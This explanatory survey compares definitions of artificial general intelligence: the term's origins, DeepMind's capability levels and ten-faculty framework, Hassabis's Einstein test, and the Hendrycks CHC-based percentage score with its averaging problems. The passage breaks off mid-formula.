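# Competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI)

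## Where the term AGI came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike software that does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Beyond that, people disagree about what the term means, and most definitions fall into three families. Under a capability definition, AGI is a system that has a stated set of human cognitive abilities at a stated level. Under a learning-efficiency definition, it is a system that can learn new skills from as little experience as a human needs. Under a task-automation definition, it is a system that can do a stated share of the work people do for pay.

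A system can satisfy one of these and fail the other two. So OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with its model GPT-6 Astra could not settle much. Two weeks later, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI was already several years old, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

### From a nanotechnology conference to a research field

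AI research began in the 1950s with the goal of building a thinking machine, but the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, possibly because the goal dates from then.

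Gubrud was writing about war. He feared that self-replicating factories, or military production run entirely by AI, would push rival powers into an arms race that neither could safely leave. The AI he had in mind would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared about whether it could replace people such as soldiers and factory managers, in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. His definition is closest to what would now be called a task-automation definition.

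Gubrud's paper did not popularize the phrase. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and his former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he chose it because it was better than the alternatives and echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

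Goertzel says the book came out in 2005. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in his online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), says 2006. A first workshop brought together around 40 researchers in 2006, followed by a conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe AGI as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains. It also controls itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". They then list what such a system should have if it is to resemble human intelligence:

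- the ability to solve problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense that a human can
- most probably, particular efficiency in particular domains
- the ability to use its general and its specialized abilities together
- the ability to learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
- the ability to get better at new types of problem with experience

They acknowledged that the list might lean too heavily on the human case. It gives no numerical thresholds, even for "variety" or "complex", and doesn't specify which human serves as the model. That was precise enough for people who mainly wanted to say what kind of project they were working on. As editors, Pennachin and Goertzel asked contributors only to be clear about which notion of intelligence they were using.

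One of those contributors, Voss (2002), had already emphasized "the ability to learn anything" instead, in *Essentials of general intelligence*. In his view, general intelligence consists of the skills needed to acquire knowledge in many domains, whatever a system knows at the start. The distinction between having abilities and acquiring them, which now separates capability definitions from learning-efficiency definitions, therefore predates the book's final title.

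The new name also divided AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to those who thought their field had become too narrow. They believed that colleagues building systems like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI at the time and considered the term "a pejorative". She argues that it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims. Yet many of those limited aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

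Goertzel evidently saw the risk of giving offence. In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said that "Real AI" had been too edgy a title because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He avoided "strong AI" partly because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who built existing systems. But the opening chapter also says that AGI, not narrow AI, is properly the field's main focus, and Wang reports that many AGI researchers regard AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because problem-specific work had taken over the name. Bryson objected to more or less this ranking. Her point about limited aims has also held up well, since language models, the first systems that many people would call general, emerged from training on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text.

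### Generality and level of performance

The phrase "human-level general intelligence" combines two different properties. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and level of performance is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it is far better at arithmetic than any person and can do nothing else. The first large language models could attempt almost anything a user could ask for in words, but they were barely articulate, so they were general but weak.

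Musser takes both examples from a discussion with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who concludes from them that "we got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a system that has mastered this task can take on an open-ended set of requests. Someone who cares only about generality can accept this conclusion, but the word "general" does not indicate how much competence is needed, so a definition that also requires competence has to specify the level.

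Goertzel made the same separation early, formally defining generality as distinct from degree of intelligence. The levels table that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 also separates the two, but everyday usage often conflates them. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean what he would call superintelligence, a system well beyond human level. The early AGI researchers saw that as a later stage and gave no special standing to human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

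### The choices behind a yes or no

By 2010 the field had a name, a conference and a journal, but no agreed criterion for success. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer admitted that when outsiders asked AGI researchers how they would know they had succeeded, their collective answer was that they did not yet know. To determine whether a system is AGI, a definition has to specify six things: which tasks count, which human the system is compared with, what to measure, how to combine the results, where the threshold lies, and what tools, money and time the system may use.

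The list of tasks expected of AGI has shrunk over the years. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to count a machine as AGI once it could walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing to the economically valuable part of that computer work. Dropping the physical tasks brought AGI closer without any improvement in the machines, which were especially bad at those tasks.

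Some readings of "general" do not start from a human's list. Wang mentions researchers who take it to mean every problem that a computer can in principle solve, and others who take it to mean being able to attempt any problem the system can represent. He says that no AGI researcher has ever proposed that a system must solve all problems.

The comparison human might be a median adult, a skilled professional or the best expert alive, and the gap between them is widest for skills that people learn through training. Most adults cannot write software, so even a bad programmer is better at it than the median adult. The median also changes over time. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that today's high schoolers pass calculus classes that people a few hundred years ago could not have passed, though today's students are not necessarily more intelligent.

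The main candidates for what to measure are performance on tasks, the speed of learning new ones, and economic output. A high test score can reflect either ability or memory. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam because it doesn't distinguish flexible ability from repetition of training data. The problem with economic output is that it depends on whether anyone uses the system, as well as on what the system can do.

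How a definition combines results across tasks strongly affects which systems qualify as AGI. Averaging lets excellent performance on one task offset failure on another. If the system must pass every task, a single failure disqualifies it. Counting the share of tasks passed falls between the two. The definition also has to set a threshold, specifying whether the system must match people or exceed them, and whether it must do so on most tasks or all.

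Definitions most easily leave out the resources a system uses. Pennachin and Goertzel imagined an IQ test for computers on which one machine scores 500 using 5,000 computers and another scores 100 using one. The first is more intelligent, but the second has more of what they called efficient intelligence, because it scores 100 points per computer while the first scores a tenth of a point. Their extreme case was AIXI, a theoretical algorithm by Marcus Hutter that assumes infinite computing power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, AIXI was among the most intelligent programs in their book. It was not intelligent at all under Wang's definition, which requires a system to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. The same issue arose in practice in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did unusually well on a set of visual puzzles. According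 to Science News, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

An invented system called Quill illustrates the effect of these choices. Suppose a definition covers five kinds of computer task, scores each out of 100, and requires the system's average score to beat the median adult's. It sets no limit on tools, cost or time.

| Task | Quill | Median adult | Skilled professional |
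|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 90 | 60 | 85 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 95 | 40 | 90 |
| Writing software | 90 | 10 | 85 |
| Reading an unfamiliar diagram | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Learning a new game | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 73 | 50 | 84 |

Quill counts as AGI under this definition because it averages 73 against the median adult's 50. Each of these four changes to the definition, made alone, reverses that result. If the comparison is with a skilled professional, Quill falls short, 73 to 84. If Quill has to match the median adult on every task, it fails on the diagram and the game. If only learning counts, the game is the only relevant task, and Quill loses to the median adult, 30 to 70. If the threshold is one and a half times the median adult's average, Quill needs 75 and misses by two points.

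If the test adds two physical tasks, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and folding laundry, and the adult scores 95 on each while Quill scores 0, the adult averages 63 and Quill 52. Adding only the coffee task would leave Quill ahead, 61 to 58, because its mathematics score offsets the zero. If Quill earned its marks by spending $3,000 a task and averages only 45 on a budget of $30, a limit on cost also changes the answer from yes to no, even though the software is the same.

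### The jagged profile

The verdict on Quill changes so easily because its scores are so uneven. Imagine a second system that also averages 73 but scores 73 on everything, including coffee and laundry. It beats the median adult on average, on each of the five original tasks, on learning alone and on the longer list. It still loses to the professional and misses the higher threshold, but twelve more points on every task would be enough for both. For a system like that, the choice of definition would mostly affect when it counted as AGI, and only by a short time.

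Real AI systems look more like Quill. They have what researchers call a jagged profile, meaning they perform above human level on some tasks and below it on others, including easy ones. A common example is that models from early 2025 and earlier could answer doctoral-level science questions but miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". That error is dated and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but AI abilities are still uneven. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, calls AI capabilities "highly jagged" and expects there could be large gaps between the dates when systems meet different definitions.

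People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so we can infer a fair amount about what a person could do outside the exam room from a short exam. Many psychologists attribute this correlation to the g factor, although Lupyan and others dispute that explanation. Mitchell warns against inferring a machine's abilities from its score in the same way, because a system that gets a human's score may not be able to do what a human with that score could do. The choice of tasks therefore matters more for a machine than for a person, since the tasks left out may be the ones it cannot do.

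The differences between definitions had no practical consequences while every system was far from meeting any of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point to TRT World, adding that the details become visible as one gets closer. Toner describes AGI as having always been a fuzzy cloud of related ideas, useful for pointing in a rough direction from a distance, and says the best systems are now inside the cloud. She counts serious claims in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while other serious people still think it is a decade or more away. Some of these people no doubt disagree about what the systems can do, but even if they agreed about every test result, they could still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved.

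## Google DeepMind: a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded, defines AGI by capability and requires a very long list of abilities. In September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a Google president, started the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The three directors concede that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps to close soon.

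The DeepMind Institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view. Google has also used a weaker definition, describing AGI in April 2025 as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks" (Google, 2025).

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (2026), Hassabis took "all" literally and included the highest forms of human creativity. He said a system would have to be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, which he considers much harder than solving one, and with a new theory of physics or genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, because athletes control their bodies in ways that robots cannot yet match. A system that did office work as well as any person but never had an original idea could count as AGI under Google's 2025 wording but not under his.

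Hassabis uses the brain as the reference because it shows what is possible. Einstein's brain had the same general architecture as everyone else's, so in his view whatever Einstein did belongs to the range of human intelligence, which the AI field originally set out to match. When Kantrowitz told him that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wished people would agree that AGI had already gone by and turn to superintelligence, Hassabis flatly disagreed and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. One advantage of the brain as a yardstick is that it stays the same while jobs, prices and software change. But nobody has a complete list of what brains can do, so the definition needs much more work before anyone can test a system against it.

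### The gaps Hassabis named in February 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive and now its chair, said that AI systems still lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, Business Standard reported.

Continual learning means learning from experience after release. Developers freeze a model after training, so it can use new information in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but cannot retain it. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he wanted a deeper form of learning that "actually changes the model over time", and that nobody had yet found the technique. DeepMind had managed something similar in board games, where its program AlphaGo Zero added to knowledge it already had, but he did not yet know whether such methods would work in the messier real world.

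He said in Delhi that systems could plan over short periods, but not over the long periods that people can.

Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean the absence of a jagged profile. In early 2026, AI systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still get elementary mathematics wrong when a question was worded in a certain way. Human experts do not usually fail at the easy version of a problem in their own field, and Hassabis thinks a truly general system would not either. His definition is therefore stricter on this point than any rule that averages scores.

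Of the three, continual learning seems to matter most to him. He told Kantrowitz that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI, and that "general" means being able to learn in any domain. His view is close to learning-efficiency definitions, except that those focus on how little experience a system needs to learn something rather than on whether it can learn it.

In an April interview, he still named continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, though by October he expected AGI within two or three years.

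### "Levels of AGI"

The most detailed attempt to turn DeepMind's idea of AGI into a scale is older than these interviews. In 2023 eight of its researchers, Legg among them, proposed a grid to replace the yes-or-no question. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, started from nine earlier formulations, ranging from Alan Turing's imitation game to the claim that the language models of 2023 already were AGI. They drew six principles from them:

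- What matters is a system's capabilities. How it achieves them, and whether it is conscious, does not.
- A definition has to cover both generality and performance.
- The tasks should be cognitive ones. A robot body makes a system more general but is not a requirement, whereas metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help, are.
- Potential is enough. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it from doing so.
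- Tests should resemble things people value in real life, including art and social skills, even where these are hard to score.
- A definition should mark out stages on the way to AGI, as the levels of driving automation do for cars.

The first principle lets DeepMind define AGI by the brain and still reject comparisons with the brain. Morris and colleagues criticize Gubrud's 1997 definition for requiring a machine to rival the brain in complexity, because language models do well without learning as humans do. DeepMind's definition refers only to what brains can do, so this criticism does not apply. Hassabis differs from his colleagues on the third principle, since he wants AGI to include physical intelligence as well.

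The grid has one column for narrow systems, which do a clearly limited set of tasks, and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The rows give the level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's service for passing small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
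| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

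"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so a system gets no credit for outperforming people who lack it. A system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, and its software would be compared with that of people who can program.

A general system's level is the highest one that it reaches or exceeds on most tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though they fail at some tasks.

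Quill, the invented system from the previous section, shows how much depends on this number. Suppose its results on the five tasks compare with those of skilled adults as follows:

| Task | Quill's percentile | Level on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 92nd | Expert |
| Solving mathematics problems | 95th | Expert |
| Writing software | 60th | Competent |
| Reading an unfamiliar diagram | 35th | Emerging |
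| Learning a new game | 4th | Below Emerging |

Everyone starts a new game unskilled, so scoring at the 4th percentile means Quill does worse than almost any beginner. If *q* is just over half, Quill is a Competent AGI, because it reaches that level on three of the five tasks. If *q* is 80%, it is an Emerging AGI. If *q* is 90%, it has no general level, because it does too poorly at the game. If learning new skills is required, which the paper leaves open, Quill has no general level whatever *q* is, and it belongs in the narrow column as a Competent system for three kinds of work. Further improvement in mathematics would not change any of these results.

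Five tasks are far too few. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, but they do not propose one, so their own placement of real systems is approximate. They can place other people's definitions more easily. They put the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's older wording, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent, and OpenAI's threshold of replacing labor at Exceptional. Hassabis's definition, which includes new physics and new art, would belong at least that high.

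The paper's latest version, from September 2025, says little about that year's systems. Its main change to the scale was to rename Level 4, previously "Virtuoso". The ratings are still dated September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore Emerging AGI (Level 1) overall. Hassabis's remark about Olympiad gold medals shows that the mathematics rating is out of date, and the 2025 version is not evidence that the models of 2025 were still at Level 1.

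### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate a system's autonomy, or how much people let it do by itself, separately from its capabilities. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1, AI is a tool for small sub-tasks; at Level 2, a consultant that takes a substantial role when asked; at Level 3, an equal collaborator; at Level 4, an expert that leads with human guidance; and at Level 5, a fully autonomous agent. Better capabilities make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a teacher may want students to write without AI, however good it is.

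Morris and colleagues separate capability from autonomy because a very capable system that only answers questions poses different risks from the same system acting without supervision. They associate the collaborator level with people forming one-sided attachments to AI, the expert level with mass job loss, and the agent level with systems that pursue the wrong goals.

They also guessed which capabilities would lead to which kind of autonomy, and they expected full autonomy to come with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. By 2026 AI agents were carrying out multistep tasks and making decisions along the way, while Legg still thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI. A good deal of autonomy has evidently come earlier than they expected. But at the paper's top level of autonomy, an agent must not only finish long tasks but also act as people intend without continuous oversight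 and consult them when necessary.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

The grid left open which tasks to test. In March 2026 a DeepMind team that again included Legg took up that question. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, used research in psychology and neuroscience to divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech, movements or computer actions
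- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a wrong impulse
- problem solving
- social cognition

The last two combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

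Their method has three steps. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and should vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it scores higher on memory than 620 people in a sample of 1,000, it is at the 62nd percentile for memory. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

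The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. "Levels of AGI" used a different comparison group. Quill, at the 60th percentile among people who can program, would rank far higher among adults in general. The new framework is therefore less demanding about specialist skills but stricter about breadth, because it tests for weaknesses in every faculty, while the old one required a certain level on most tasks. Some unevenness within a faculty could still go undetected if testers score it simply by combining its task results.

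Burnell and colleagues set no score at which a system becomes AGI. In their view, a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. A system that scores above the human median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of tasks covers everything that people can do.

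That last caution matters for Hassabis because his definition depends on very rare people, and a sample of a thousand adults is unlikely to include an Einstein. The framework also has no separate faculty for creativity. Burnell and colleagues consider creativity hard to measure objectively, since judging whether something new is also good is highly subjective, and they cover it only through related abilities such as switching between ways of thinking. The framework does include two of Hassabis's three gaps, with continual learning under learning and memory, and planning under executive functions. The third, consistency, has no category. Inconsistency is treated mainly as measurement noise, when a system gives very different answers to the same task on different occasions.

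Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a model together with its harness, the software that sets its tools and its memory between requests, because people use the whole system. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness. Tools can also change what a test measures, so that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet.

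For now this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judge that earlier efforts, including a percentage score from Hendrycks and colleagues, lack breadth and robust comparisons with people. But they also find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to help fill these gaps.

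### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Hassabis uses a single threshold for AGI, but Legg described two in a December 2025 podcast interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond both.

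According to Video Highlight's summary of the interview, *The arrival of AGI*, the lower threshold is meant to avoid a standard that is too high or too low. A bar at the level of great scientists would exclude nearly all people, and a much lower one would admit systems that fail at things almost anyone can do. Legg did not think the systems of late 2025 met even the minimal standard. StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) reports that he considered them superhuman in languages and general knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and continual learning.

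The term "minimal AGI" is still in use. Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that he remained "comfortable" with even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. CNA's account does not use the term "full AGI", but the institute's definition, which Legg signed that same week, describes much the same thing.

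Legg's forecast of even odds by 2028 is for the lesser system, and in December he expected full AGI to take another three to six years. Someone who read the launch essay and then the forecast could easily conclude that the even odds were for a machine with every human ability.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis has suggested a test for the top end of his definition, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported from Delhi as the "Einstein Test". It would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post critical of his forecasts, quotes him asking earlier whether a system could find relativity with the information Einstein had. He thought the systems of the time were far from it.

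The cutoff date prevents the model from answering from memory. An ordinary language model has read many explanations of general relativity, so producing another doesn't show that it could have discovered the theory. A model that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to make the discovery itself. It would have a good start, because the mathematics of curved spaces existed and Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had even calculated how far the sun's gravity should bend starlight, though his figure was half the correct one. The model would still have to recognize that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations that describe it.

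The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than language models now train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. A success would be worthless if a few later documents were included in the training data. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space would reveal the discovery. Even asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would give the system the question, and Hassabis regards finding the right question as harder than answering it. A system that passed could also still make elementary mistakes elsewhere, in which case it would not be AGI by his own standard.

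Kantrowitz raised the objection that a system able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have done these things, which he said is rare but possible with a human brain. He would reserve the word "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. Asia Business Daily seems to have understood the proposal in a similar way to the objection, since its headline has Hassabis saying that AGI must surpass human intelligence.

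The objection is right about individuals, because almost every human being would fail the test. Nearly every physicist of 1911 could have read the same papers as Einstein and did not find the theory, yet nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence. Hassabis avoids this problem by comparing the machine with the human brain as a type. The test is then not superhuman, because one human brain has passed it. This is consistent with "Levels of AGI", where a superhuman system has to outperform everyone, not just equal the best person. But if one success among a generation of physicists is enough to credit the human brain with the ability, a machine should also get many attempts, and a fair test would have to specify how many.

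The reply is weaker when applied to Hassabis's whole list, because no single human brain has done everything on it. A system that could do physics like Einstein, found a school of painting like Picasso and play sport like a professional would only equal the best person in each field, but its combined range would exceed that of anyone who has ever lived.

Hassabis could answer that the same type of brain can become a physicist's or a painter's, and that it should be compared with a type of machine that could be trained as either. But then a family of specialist systems built to one design might qualify as AGI, whereas the institute's definition requires one system with all the capabilities. Legg's minimal AGI doesn't have this problem because it requires only what most people can do, and most people could not have discovered general relativity.

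## Hendrycks and colleagues: a percentage score from human intelligence tests

Two months before Legg described his minimal AGI, 33 researchers proposed a capability definition with a similar threshold and a percentage score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. A score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% (58% in the paper's first version).

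The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, works at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing language models. They wanted to measure human-level AI rather than what they call economy-level AI, so they left out physical skills and the specialist knowledge that employers pay for. They also avoided defining AGI by profit, because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions.

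### How psychologists arrived at the list

The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the results of many tests. Researchers give a large group of people a wide range of tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests are related, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

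Suppose people take two verbal tests, vocabulary and general knowledge, and two spatial tests, mentally rotating shapes and mentally folding them. The correlation is 0.7 between the two verbal tests, 0.7 between the two spatial tests, and 0.3 between any verbal test and any spatial one. The simplest explanation is that people have a verbal ability and a spatial ability, each of which affects two of the tests. But verbal and spatial scores also correlate a little, so the two abilities must be related, and an analyst can represent what they share as a more general factor above them both.

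That general factor is the *g* that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the factor-analytic research and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, merged Carroll's layers with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's older theory. McGrew's comparison of the two models lists 16 broad abilities, and the bottom layer has more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

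Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite its critics. Since the late 1990s, publishers have drawn on CHC to revise almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests. To assess AI, Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains based on CHC's broad abilities, leaving out those related to smell, touch and movement. Each domain counts for 10 points.

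| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle drawn inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hear two series of notes and say whether they match | 2 | 4 |
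| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

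DeepMind's later list of ten faculties overlaps with this one but comes with no total score.

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed benchmark. Graders score a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so a company cannot pass just by training its model on a known set of questions. Two graders can arrive at different totals, a disadvantage Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. Since the list runs from calculus to musical judgment, many well-educated adults would presumably score less than 100%.

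Because the domains are borrowed from psychology, nobody can drop the inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this advantage, but separates the origin of CHC from later choices, such as how to adapt and weight the tests. Factor analysis of human scores gives no reason to value speed as highly as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasize breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable.

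### GPT-5's missing points

GPT-5 scored none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage, the biggest gap in its profile. Four of those points are for forming associations, such as learning a user's preference and applying it unprompted from then on. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for remembering things exactly. GPT-5 could do these things within a conversation but not across sessions, because it lacked the continual learning that Hassabis also found missing.

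Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, examined the gaps with the editor Laura Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They thought ordinary research and engineering would probably close all of them except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

GPT-5 lost 16 points on images and sound, even more than on memory storage, but the losses are spread over several rows of the table. It got full marks for working memory with text but lost 6 points on working memory with images and sounds. It lost another 6 on visual processing and 4 on auditory processing. Poor vision probably lowered its reasoning score too. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, when they received the patterns as text. So the ten domains are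 less separate than the equal weights suggest, and a model that processed images better could improve in four of them at once.

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from their paper. When Khoja reposted the essay he wrote with Hiscott, he said newer models had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

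In September 2026, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition, objected that Huang had offered no definition. The Hendrycks definition might have been useful here, but according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus instead used ten requirements of his own from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

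### What an average can hide

A system that scored 58% in all ten domains would get the same AGI score as one that scored 0% in one domain, 60% in eight and 100% in one, because both have an arithmetic mean of 58%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be 58% for the first system but 0% for the second, because one of its scores is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the arithmetic mean wrongly lets a strength make up for a total failure. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages that includes both of the means above. For domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the average is

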